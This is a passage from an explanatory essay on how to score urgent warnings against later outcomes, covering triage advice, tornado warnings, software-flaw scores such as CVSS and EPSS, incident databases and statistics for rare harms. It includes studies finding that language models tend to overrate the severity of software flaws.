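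Jang and colleagues then trained a model to argue separately for each outcome and to answer without first giving a verdict. Across five sets of patient data, this cut the average calibration error by 82.8% compared with the strongest earlier method based on a language model. This gives some support to asking for a probability before a recommendation. The result may not fully apply to percentages that a model states in words, because those can differ from its internal probabilities.

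### A bad outcome after sound advice

Even a complete and accurate record can mislead someone judging a single decision. The discerning nurse told 800 callers with a 1.25% risk to wait, and 10 of them came to harm. Her advice to all 800 was correct because their risk was below the 5% threshold for action. But an inquiry would see ten files in which a patient described chest pain, a nurse said it could wait, and the patient then died or went into intensive care. A reviewer who knows the outcome will easily pick out a symptom that looks like a missed warning, and may forget that hundreds of other callers described the same symptom and were fine.

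Sax and colleagues build this kind of hindsight into their rules by assuming that the nurse knew exactly which treatments the patient would need. About 24,000 visits at level 3 counted as under-triaged because the patient later received one class of critical drug. In about half of these, the drug was a concentrated sugar solution, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. Some of those patients may have had normal blood sugar on arrival and become ill during a long wait without food. The researchers accept that their rules can't fully allow for patients who get worse unexpectedly after triage. A short window reduces the problem, because a patient who needs a breathing tube within an hour was probably already very ill at triage.

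A bad outcome is still evidence, and a reviewer shouldn't ignore it. Suppose that before learning the outcome, a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the nurse misread a caller whose risk was really 20%, and a 90% chance that the risk was 1.25% as she judged. If the caller comes to harm, the chance that she misread the case rises to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.0125) = 64%.

If the caller is fine, the chance that the nurse made a mistake falls only to about 8%. Harm to the caller is a good reason to review the file, but even then there is a 36% chance in this example that she didn't make a mistake.

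To settle that, an inquiry has to look at what she knew when she gave the advice. It could give its reviewers only that information, as Wong and Wong did with their expert nurses, and mix the ten bad cases with uneventful ones so that the reviewers can't assume that every case they see ended badly. If they would also have told most of the ten to wait, the nurse's advice was probably sound. If they judge the ten urgent much more often than the others, she probably missed something in the information she had.

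## Can incident logs and warning archives supply the outcomes?

Weather services archive their warnings, and security researchers keep public lists of software flaws and of those attackers have exploited. A tornado warning can't cause the tornado it predicts, whereas a triage level can lead to the treatment that seems to confirm it. The warning can still affect whether anyone notices and reports the tornado.

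### What a usable log contains

A scorer can grade urgency from a log only if it contains:

- every warning, including those that came to nothing
- the cases in which the adviser gave no warning
- the time of each warning, fixed before anyone knew the outcome
- a window within which the harm had to occur
- an outcome that someone recorded in the same way whether or not there had been a warning.

Most incident logs lack the first two, because people open an entry only when something goes wrong. Suppose a bank's monitoring software pages an engineer whenever it expects a server to fail within the hour, and the engineer can prepare for the failure but not prevent it. The year's incident log lists 50 failures, 40 of which followed a page (the figures are invented).

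| | Server failed | Server did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer paged | 40 | Not in the log |
| Engineer not paged | 10 | Not in the log |

The log shows 10 misses and a detection rate of 80%, but not how many pages the software sent that year. With the burst pipe's penalties of 0.95 for a miss and 0.05 for a false alarm, the total penalty would be 12.5 for 100 pages and 507.5 for 10,000. A record of the pages alone leaves out the failures that came without a page.

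The bottom right cell matters less because quiet hours without a page add no penalty. A scorer can compare two systems without counting those hours, provided both systems monitored the same servers. The scorer does need the count to calculate the base rate or the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that triggered a warning.

The remaining requirements keep warnings from being scored too generously. An engineer who writes up a failure the next morning may remember a vague alert as a clear warning, so the log should keep each page as the software sent it. Without a time window, a page in March could count as a correct warning of a failure in June. And if the monitoring software itself opens the log entries, the failures it missed may never appear, which would make its record look perfect.

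### Matching tornado warnings to tornadoes

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, from the service's parent agency, NOAA. Each warning covers a stated area and period, and the service compares it with spotters' sightings and surveys of storm damage. A warning is correct if a tornado struck the area while the warning was in force, and a false alarm otherwise. A tornado that struck where no warning was in force is a miss. Anyone can run a rough, unofficial version of this comparison with the Iowa Environmental Mesonet's *IEM Cow (NWS Storm Based Warning Verification)*, which automatically matches warnings to storm reports for any local office since June 2005.

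Whether a warning counts as correct depends on how large an area it covers. Until October 2007 a warning covered an entire county, but forecasters now issue one for each storm. A tornado at the far end of the county would have made the old kind of warning correct but not necessarily the new kind. A rise in false alarms after that date therefore wouldn't show that forecasters had become worse.

A July 2025 evaluation by the Department of Commerce's inspector general found that the service had met its target for false alarms in 9 of the last 12 years. Over the same period, it consistently missed its targets for detection and for lead time, the time between a warning and the tornado. Forecasters who wait for stronger evidence before warning would produce this pattern, because waiting reduces false alarms but leads to more misses and later warnings. A lenient target for false alarms and strict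 targets for the other two would also produce it, so the pattern alone can't show that forecasters are too cautious about warning.

Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* reports the detection rate, false alarm ratio, critical success index and bias of Canada's tornado warnings. Bias is above 1 for over-warning and below 1 for under-warning. A bias of 1, which the assessment describes as usually optimal, means issuing exactly as many warnings as there are tornadoes. That is a poor aim when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The plumber gave sound advice when he recommended 100 night visits to prevent about five floods, even though his bias on those pipes was about 20.

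Canadian forecasters add a "tornado tag" to some severe thunderstorm warnings. In 2022, 1,660 severe thunderstorm warnings (43%) carried the tag. If the tags counted as tornado warnings, forecasters would probably have fewer misses and many more false alarms. A scorer should decide how to count these hedged warnings before looking at the outcomes.

Observers also miss some tornadoes, especially in rural areas, where there are fewer people to see them. The official database therefore has too few rural tornadoes, and a correct warning over empty farmland can be recorded as a false alarm. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019) estimates how many tornadoes went unreported in the central United States between 1975 and 2016.

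A warning can make a tornado more likely to be reported, because it gives spotters a reason to watch the sky and forecasters a reason to ask about damage. Suppose forecasters issue 100 warnings, 30 of them followed by a tornado, and another 20 tornadoes strike without a warning. If observers find 27 of the 30 but only 10 of the 20, the recorded detection rate is 27/37, or 73%, although the true rate is 60%. The recorded false alarm ratio is slightly too high, at 73% instead of 70%. To correct this, survey teams would have to search just as hard after storms that drew no warning, or at least after a random sample of them.

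### Severe flaws and exploited flaws

Software security has a more complete archive. Each publicly known flaw gets an identifier, called a CVE, and usually a rating under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how the rating works. An assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether the attack exposes data, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9 and above are "critical".

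Security teams often treat "critical" as "fix this now", but CVSS gives neither a probability nor a time window, so a critical rating isn't wrong if nobody ever exploits the flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each flaw a probability, updated daily, that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days, but doesn't estimate the damage or allow for a particular company's defences. In the cost-loss rule, EPSS helps estimate p and CVSS helps estimate L, and a company deciding whether to patch tonight needs both. It also needs the chance that attackers will use the flaw against its own systems, which may be far lower than the chance that they will use it somewhere.

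Daily EPSS scores are close to an ideal log. They cover both attacked and unattacked flaws, they have a fixed window, and the archive preserves each day's forecasts. The outcome is harder to obtain. The usual source, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), records when the agency listed a flaw, not when attackers first used it.

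In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used this catalogue to compare the two systems. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, took the top 5% of flaws under each system, and counted how many of those entered the catalogue in the next 180 days.

| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
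| Flaws each system could pick | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, picked by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, picked by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties | 3–9 | 1–5 |
| Flaws left out because the catalogue already had them | 92 | 33 |

EPSS clearly outperformed CVSS in 2025, but the early 2026 result is uncertain because it depends on how ties in CVSS scores were broken. In early 2026, 1,434 flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 for the last 589 places. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at that score for 1,678 places. The researchers filled these places by publication date. A different tie-break could have given CVSS up to 9 of the 40 flaws in 2025, still well short of EPSS, but it could have reversed the order in early 2026.

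Over half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list. Of the 1,919 flaws that EPSS picked in 2025, fewer than 1% entered the catalogue, though that rate was still about eight times the base rate of 0.10%. Whether it justifies immediate work depends on the costs of a patch and a break-in.

The bottom row of the table matters most for urgency. By day 30, 92 flaws from 2025 were already in the catalogue, more than twice as many as entered it over the following 180 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo reasonably left these 92 out, because a known attack needs no forecast. Their comparison therefore covers mostly the slower cases, whereas "patch tonight" is a claim about the first few days. Testing that claim would require scores from the day of publication, and some of the flaws would already have been under attack by then.

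Late listing can also make a good forecast look wrong. The flaw CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 0.638 on 18 January 2026 and entered the catalogue on 11 March, 52 days later. If a scorer takes the listing date as the start of exploitation, it falls outside the 30-day window and the Brier penalty is 0.638², or 0.41. If attackers had actually begun within the 30 days, the penalty should have been (1 − 0.638)², or 0.13. Martinuz and Ceravolo therefore don't treat their counts as a test of calibration.

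Both groups predate the current version of EPSS. Empirical Security, which helped create the system, announced a release on 15 June 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here* and claimed a 23% improvement. Repeating the comparison on newer flaws would be a better guide than the developer's own figure.

### Attacks that nobody detects

No catalogue contains every attack. Empirical Security's *EPSS Model* defines the forecast as the probability of exploitation activity "being observed", so EPSS could be perfectly calibrated for observed attacks and still understate how often attacks happen.

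Many attacks also reach very few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all flaws known to have been exploited were never seen in more than 0.02% of organisations. A security company monitoring 1,000 randomly chosen organisations with sensors that never failed would have at most an 18% chance of seeing an attack on any given one of those flaws. Flaws that attackers use only against a few chosen targets are the most likely to remain recorded as "never exploited". And as with tornadoes, an alarming score may lead defenders to look harder for attacks on that flaw than on others.

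The choice of catalogue also matters. CISA usually requires credible evidence of exploitation before listing a flaw. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the security company VulnCheck keeps a larger list of 4,599 flaws, which includes CISA's.

Records of one flaw in Ghost, a program for running websites, differ widely. On 26 May 2026, Thailand's computer emergency team described a campaign exploiting the flaw that had affected more than 700 domains, in ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026). *CVE-2026-26980 (GCVE-0-2026-26980)* (2026), a record from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, confirms the exploitation but says it was first seen on 21 September. It also lists the flaw as not yet in CISA's catalogue. A scorer who relied on that catalogue in September would have counted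 any urgent warning about Ghost as a false alarm.

### Severity ratings from language models

Language models now rate the severity of software flaws, and researchers usually check the ratings against those of human reviewers. Feng and colleagues gave eight models 240 reports from Huntr, a site where researchers report flaws for rewards. They compared the models' ratings with those agreed between the researcher who reported the flaw and the software's owner. The best combination of model and prompt matched the agreed severity level for 49.6% of reports, while answering "medium" every time would have matched it for 39.2%.

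The models' mistakes were mostly overestimates of severity. Under every prompting method, each model overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as such.

Feng and colleagues trace this partly to how people write the reports. Rewards usually grow with severity, so reporters describe what a flaw could lead to, and models treat that possibility as demonstrated. Models also tend to fill gaps in the report with the worst case. An assessor can justify a high rating with one plausible route to disaster, but a report seldom gives enough information to rule out every worse route, as a low rating requires. An adviser who hears a caller's symptoms over the phone faces the same difficulty.

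Most of the eight models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, but a newer one made a similar mistake. One report said that a website let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers separated the reporter's claims from the observed effects, the score fell to 4.2. It is hard to say which score was right, because Huntr rated the flaw 8.1 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 3.5.

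*FORGE* (2026) cites a study by Al Haddad and colleagues in which language models also gave overly high answers on SSVC, a decision procedure for prioritising flaws. Combining several models' answers may not help much. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rating more than 31,000 flaws tended to get the same ones wrong, so combining their answers brought only a small improvement.

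A more recent comparison comes from the AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software and pays outside security firms to review them. Anthropic (2026) compares the two sets of ratings for 1,868 findings, as of 2 November:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
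| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings matched the firms' in 88.0% of cases. This is less impressive given that the firms rated most findings "high", so a model that always answered "high" would have matched 65%. Claude's rating was higher than the firm's in 169 cases and lower in 56. The firms were least likely to keep Claude's "critical" ratings, which matter most for urgency. They kept only 170 of 302, or 56%.

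Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings for reporting, and the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. If Claude wrongly rated a dangerous flaw as low, a reviewer may never have looked at it. The table is therefore much better at showing which flaws Claude overrated than which it underrated. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the firms could see Claude's rating before choosing their own. Seeing it would tend to raise agreement.

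A smaller sample gave a much worse result. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports figures compiled by Echo, a software security company, for 27 published flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Independent scorers and the software's maintainers disagreed with the model's severity rating for 14 of the 27, judging it too high in 13 cases, and kept only one of its eight "critical" ratings.

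Part of the difference probably comes from the maintainers' knowledge of how people use the software. For example, Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a workflow program, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential to use it. The 27 flaws were also an early and unusual group, so neither 88% nor 48% is a reliable estimate of how often such a model would agree with maintainers in general.

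SecurityWeek reports that the testing company XBOW found that Mythos tended to overstate the practical relevance of its findings. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the same prompt produced different severity rankings on repeated runs. A scorer should therefore decide in advance which run counts, or average over several, because choosing a run afterwards could make the model look more accurate than it is.

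### Agreement is not confirmation

All of these comparisons use expert labels, so they can show whether a model exaggerates by the standards of people who know the software, but not whether those standards predict attacks. The results from Martinuz and Ceravolo give reason to doubt that they do. A model that copied the published CVSS scores perfectly would also have picked only 5 of the 40 flaws from 2025 that later entered the catalogue.

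VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) has the best figures on recorded attacks against flaws that AI systems found. Attackers are known to have exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI assistance. This is about the same rate as for all flaws published in that half-year (CyberScoop, 2026). Anthropic's programme accounted for 126 published flaws, and attackers had exploited one of them, probably the flaw in Ghost, which Anthropic lists among its own findings.

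These outcomes don't show how well the AI systems judged urgency, because VulnCheck grouped the flaws by who found them, not by how severe the systems said they were. The 1.3% rate would be consistent with well-judged ratings if the systems had rated most of the 14 exploited flaws critical, and with useless ratings if the 14 were spread evenly across the severity levels. The low rate doesn't prove that the systems exaggerated either, since maintainers may have patched many of the flaws before attackers could use them.

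Anthropic already has much of what a proper test would need. It publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company records Claude's severity rating before any outside review. It also publishes a hash of the document containing each finding's details, which will no longer match if anyone alters the document. Readers can later use the hash to check that the rating hasn't changed since the hash was published.

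The seal shows that a rating was written before any attack that happens after the hash is published, which is what a scorer needs. It is weaker evidence that Claude's rating came before the firm's, because Anthropic may compute the hash after the firm has reported, and the sealed document can contain both ratings. Readers have to trust Anthropic's records on which rating came first.

*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, by the VulnCheck researcher Garrity, criticised an early version of the ledger for leaving out the CVSS answers behind each rating. Without them, nobody can tell which assumption made a rating too high. The ledger also listed CVE numbers for only 14 of its 27 revealed findings, although all 27 had been assigned one. A scorer needs that number to look a flaw up in the catalogues of exploited flaws. With complete numbers, the scorer could check every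 finding in the ledger, including those rated low, and count how many in each severity band attackers exploited within a fixed period after publication.

None of the studies described here scores an AI system's expressed urgency against later incidents. Some compare a model's ratings with reviewers' ratings, and others count attacks without regard to a model's ratings. They also deal only with software flaws, not with operational alerts like the bank's pages.

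### Databases of AI incidents

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gather reports of harm involving AI systems, largely from the press. As sources of outcomes, they have the same gaps as the bank's log, because they too are incident logs in the narrow sense.

The largest gap in an incident database is the denominator, the total number of people who received the advice. Suppose the database contained 20 cases in which a chatbot told someone with chest pain to wait and the person died. That would be one death in ten if the chatbot had given the advice to 200 such people, and one in a million if it had given it to 20 million. The entries would look the same in either case, although the first rate would be a scandal and the second might be better than most doctors could manage.

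Incident logs contain almost no false alarms, because a man who spends a night in an emergency department after a chatbot frightened him is unlikely to make the news. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would therefore have few incidents recorded against it. Entries often describe what went wrong but omit the exact advice, when it was given, or any probability the system stated. Journalists are also much more likely to hear about some harms than others, such as those that lead a family to sue.

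These databases can still help investigators find possible misses. If an entry describes a death after reassuring advice, they have reason to obtain the full conversation and ask reviewers what the chatbot should have inferred from it. To estimate how often this happens, they would need the developer's records, which also include conversations that ended well or that nobody followed up. The developer usually doesn't know what happened to the users, so it would have to contact a random sample of them.

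## How much can be learned when the harm is rare?

Even a complete log of warnings and outcomes may contain very few harms. If an adviser warns people who each have a 1-in-1,000 risk, and none of them acts, about 999 of every 1,000 will come to no harm. The scorer must then judge the adviser almost entirely on cases in which no harm occurred.

### What an uneventful record rules out

Suppose 300 people receive an urgent warning, none of them acts on it, and none comes to harm. If each had a 1% risk, the chance that all 300 would escape harm would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 cases without harm are therefore just enough to rule out an average risk above 1%. Ruling out an average risk above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such cases.

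The upper limit after n independent cases without harm is the risk p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works well for more than 30 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from endoscopic operations. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital, short of beds with heart monitors, that put 100 low-risk patients in ordinary beds and saw no cardiac arrests. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

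The number of cases a scorer needs depends on the action threshold. If the threshold is 5%, about 60 uneventful cases can show that an adviser's warnings weren't worth heeding on average. If acting costs only a thousandth of the loss, the threshold is 0.1% and the scorer needs about 3,000. Warnings about the gravest harms can justify action at the smallest probabilities, so they take the most cases to discredit.

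The limit also holds only if someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no harm" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed each patient. If the records include only half of all harms, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the risk itself. Drug regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to classify the frequency of some side effects first reported after a drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

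A deliberately high estimate of a false-positive rate can make a danger look smaller. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a screening test for rare metabolic disorders that had correctly given about 13,000 negative results before Smith's newborn daughter tested positive. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false-positive rate. Since the disorder affected about one baby in 250,000, that limit implies less than a 2% chance that she had it. Their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, implies a chance of about 5%. The same calculation applies to the first alarm from a system that has long been silent.

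### The Brier and logarithmic scores at low risks

When harm is rare, the Brier score barely separates an accurate forecaster from one who denies the danger. At a true risk of 1%, the correct forecast has an expected penalty of

0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099.

If harm occurs in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always says 0 gets a penalty of 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.0100. There is a 37% chance that 100 cases will include no harm, and then this forecaster scores better than anyone who gave a higher probability.

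By contrast, the logarithmic score gives a forecast of 0 an infinite penalty if the harm occurs, because its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The table gives the expected penalties when the true risk is 1%.

| Forecast | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | Infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0100 | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 3% | 0.0103 | 0.065 |
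| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

If the true risk is 1%, the Brier score on average penalizes a forecast of 3% more than one of 0.1%, while the logarithmic score penalizes 0.1% more. The Brier score depends on the difference from the true risk, and 0.1% is closer to 1% than 3% is. The logarithmic score depends more on the ratio, and 0.1% is too low by a factor of ten while 3% is too high by a factor of three.

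Serafini, Naylor and colleagues point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) that a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true risk. They use a true risk of 0.1%, which is comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. If that estimate was right, a seismologist who called an earthquake impossible could have expected a better Brier score than one who put the chance at 0.3%. They suggest that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems better, because false certainty can put lives at risk.

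However, a single surprise can dominate a logarithmic score. If an adviser forecasts a 0.01% chance of harm in each of 1,000 cases and one harm occurs, the penalty is 9.2 for that case and about 0.1 for the other 999 combined. A scorer who uses this rule should probably set a minimum permitted probability in advance, so that one careless forecast of 0 doesn't make the rest of the record irrelevant.

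Neither score makes up for a shortage of harms. Serafini and colleagues compared forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033% over 10,000 cases, using confidence intervals to decide whether the data favoured either. More than 12 events would favour the higher forecast, fewer than 2 would favour the lower, and anything in between would be inconclusive. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 10 events would be expected, and roughly four in five archives of this size would be inconclusive, even though one forecast is three times the other.

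Ranking advisers against each other can introduce bias. Earthquake researchers have used a gambling score that treats each probability as a bet and shares out the stakes once the outcome is known. With three or more forecasters, this score is improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect to win more by misstating the risk. It favours those who depart from the average of the others. For example, if the true risk is 0.1% and a rival says 0.4%, a forecaster can expect to win more by saying 0 than by saying 0.1%.

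### Judging forecasters only after disasters

When forecasts are scored only on the disasters that occurred, forecasters have an incentive to keep predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, an "extremist" who added the same large amount to every prediction scored far worse than the perfect forecaster over all cases, but slightly better among the largest 5% of outcomes.

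The reversal comes from luck, which accounted for two-thirds of the variance in the outcomes. Very large outcomes are usually due partly to luck. The perfect forecaster can't predict that part, but the extremist's constant exaggeration happens to make up for it. When luck played a small enough part, the perfect forecaster scored better even among the largest outcomes. The dilemma is therefore worst for harms that are hard to predict.

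The same thing happened with real forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. The model that predicted growth best over all quarters did worse than a simpler one when Lerch and colleagues counted only the weakest tenth or so of quarters. In the quarters with the highest inflation, all four of their models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the incentives of someone who predicts a financial crisis every year. That person loses nothing in the good years, because nobody checks, and gets television interviews and book sales when a crisis comes.

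His remedy is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Of all the callers the discerning nurse gave a 20% risk, exactly 20% came to harm, and her 1.25% forecasts were just as accurate. The 50 callers who came to harm included 40 from the first group and 10 from the second. If a reviewer averages the forecasts for only those 50, the result is 16.25%, and she seems to have badly underestimated their danger because all of them came to harm.

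Choosing cases by outcome makes even a perfect forecaster look biased. Tichy gives the example of supermarket goods that sold nothing on a particular day. The forecasts for all of them were too high, because the forecaster had expected some sales of each. Similarly, any forecast below 100% will look too low for a caller who came to harm.

When callers are grouped by forecast, each group must also be large enough to contain some harms. Among 500 callers who each have a 0.1% risk, there is a 61% chance that nobody comes to harm. A scorer can use wider groups, such as all forecasts below 1%, but then can't tell whether the adviser was right to give one caller a risk of 0.1% and another 0.9%.

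### Borrowing evidence from similar warnings

Pooling different kinds of warning is the most obvious way to get more cases. Suppose an adviser gives ten kinds of warning, each to 300 people who ignore it, and nobody comes to harm. With 3,000 uneventful cases, the upper limit on the average risk is 0.1%. But one kind could still carry a risk of nearly 1% if the other nine carried almost none. The scorer therefore learns little about any one kind of warning from pooling, unless there is reason to think that their risks are similar.

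A scorer can state that assumption as a prior, a probability distribution for the risk before seeing the new data. Winkler and colleagues do this for a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The new one has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Suppose an analyst expects the new agent's risk to average 0.15% and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. Combining this prior with the data from the 167 patients lowers the upper limit to 0.11%.

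Most of that improvement comes from the assumption that the agents are alike. That seems reasonable for two drugs that do the same job, and the limit stayed below 0.4% when Winkler and colleagues made the prior weaker or stronger while keeping its average at 0.15%. The assumption is more doubtful for an adviser who starts warning about something new, because her record on chest pain may be a poor guide to her judgement of headaches. If the scorer assumes it is a good guide, the limit will look more precise than the evidence justifies.

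### Giving extreme outcomes more weight

A scorer might try to correct for rarity by counting the harmful cases more heavily. However, if the scorer multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever harm occurs, the rule is no longer proper. An adviser who believes the risk is 1% does best by stating

(10 × 0.01)/(10 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 9.2%.

Proper weighted scoring rules avoid this by putting the weights on levels of the outcome, such as amounts of rain, before anyone knows which level will occur. The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score gives larger weights to the Brier penalties for the amounts that matter most. A forecaster who gave extreme rain a high probability is still penalized on a dry day. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster again beat the extremist when all the weight was on the region of the largest 5% of outcomes, with an average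 penalty of 0.018 against 0.575.

These rules help only when the harm varies in severity. If the outcome is death or survival, there are no levels of severity to weight, and the scorer can only choose which action thresholds matter most.

Weighting also can't replace missing data. Lerch and colleagues found little consistent benefit from using weighted rules instead of ordinary ones to detect which of two forecasts was superior. If no outcome in the sample reaches the weighted region, the forecaster who gave that region the lower probability automatically scores better. In one experiment, they drew samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution prone to extremes. As they moved the weight further into the extremes, two of the three weighted rules increasingly favoured the forecast that understated the extremes.

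### Near misses and early signs

Near misses and early signs of harm are more common than the harm itself, so they seem to offer more evidence. Suppose 1,000 callers stay at home after an urgent warning and none dies, but heart monitors show that 50 of them had a dangerous rhythm that stopped without treatment. If every death results from such a rhythm, the risk of death is the chance of having one multiplied by the chance that it kills.

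The first chance is about 5%. The second has an upper limit of 3/50, or 6%, because the scorer has only 50 cases without a death. Multiplying the two gives 0.3%, the same limit the rule of three gives for 1,000 uneventful cases without monitors. The near misses therefore don't lower the limit unless other evidence shows how often they are fatal. If a large earlier study had found that one such rhythm in 200 was fatal, the estimated risk of death would be 0.025%, provided the callers resembled the patients in that study.

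Scoring two advisers on near misses can also rank them differently from scoring them on the real harm. In the Australian rainfall comparison, 524 cases passed 50 mm and only 114 passed 100 mm, so a scorer might substitute the lower threshold for the higher one. The official forecasts had the lower penalty at 50 mm, but the automated system had the lower penalty at 100 mm. Both gaps are small and may be due to chance, but they show that a scorer can't assume the two thresholds will give the same ranking.

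Taggart and colleagues propose smaller penalties for near misses, but these require a way to measure how far the outcome was from the threshold. A scorer can see that 98 mm of rain nearly reached 100 mm, but it is much harder to measure how close a healthy caller came to a heart attack. It is probably better to ask the adviser for a separate probability of each early sign, because the scorer can then grade those forecasts without treating the signs as equivalent to the harm.

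### How little a large archive can hold

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent. Suppose a forecaster issues flood warnings for ten houses in each of 300 storms, and in any one storm either all ten houses flood or none does. If no house ever floods, there are 3,000 uneventful warnings but only 300 independent tests, so the upper limit is 1% rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent warnings would give.

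In the rainfall archive, one storm can soak many places at once, so Taggart and colleagues compared the two systems' average scores for each day. These averages differed on only 32 of the 731 days. Even those days weren't fully independent, because score differences on consecutive days had a correlation of 0.34.

The official forecasts' average penalty was about 0.15 per thousand forecasts higher than the automated system's. A standard 95% interval, which treats days as independent, is −0.94 to 1.23. Allowing for correlation between nearby days widens the interval by 30%, to −1.26 to 1.55. After two years and nearly 79,000 forecasts, the official penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 18% below the automated system's to 22% above it.

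Taggart and colleagues also resampled the archive in blocks of 27 consecutive days, to keep neighbouring days together, and got a similar interval. But all these methods have difficulty with data that are mostly zeros, and the choice between them can affect the conclusion. When the researchers tested whether a higher warning threshold would have improved the official forecasts' score, the block method's 95% interval excluded zero, but the other correlation-adjusted interval narrowly included it. They call for more research on the problem.

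### A warning about something that can happen only once

Some warnings have no archive. Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 10% chance of bursting this winter, a colleague says 0.1%, and a town official thinks the two are equally likely to be right. The official should lower the probability that the engineer is right from 50% to 47% if the dam holds, and raise it to 99% if the dam bursts.

A winter without a burst is therefore almost no evidence against the engineer's 10% forecast. A burst would be strong evidence against her colleague, but it wouldn't show that 10% was right, since 50% or 90% would have fitted even better. Checking her calibration takes more than one event. If she repeated the forecast every year, about 29 winters without a burst would count heavily against a constant 10% risk, but the people living below the dam can't wait that long to decide. If a catastrophe would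 leave nobody to keep records, every surviving record will show that it didn't happen, however high the risk was.

The official could look at the engineer's record on other questions, but that helps only if skill on those questions carries over to this one. There is some evidence that forecasting ability is partly general. Lerch and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of experts on world events, which found that accuracy depended strongly on how the experts thought. Those who relied on one big idea tended to make overly extreme forecasts and were less accurate than those who drew on many smaller ideas. Experts who received more media attention were also less accurate.

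Having predicted one earlier disaster is weak evidence that someone forecasts well. In a 2010 study that Lerch and colleagues also discuss, Denrell and Fang found that the economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Both studies concern forecasters who answered many questions with known outcomes, so neither shows whether a good forecaster of elections or inflation would also be good at judging an unprecedented catastrophe.

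An adviser who is good at forecasting common harms may not be good at forecasting rare ones. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a thousand near 20% would be followed by about 200 events, enough to test calibration well at that level, while a thousand near 0.1% would be followed by about one. An adviser with an excellent record on common harms could therefore overstate the probability of rare ones tenfold, and it would be hard to tell from her record.

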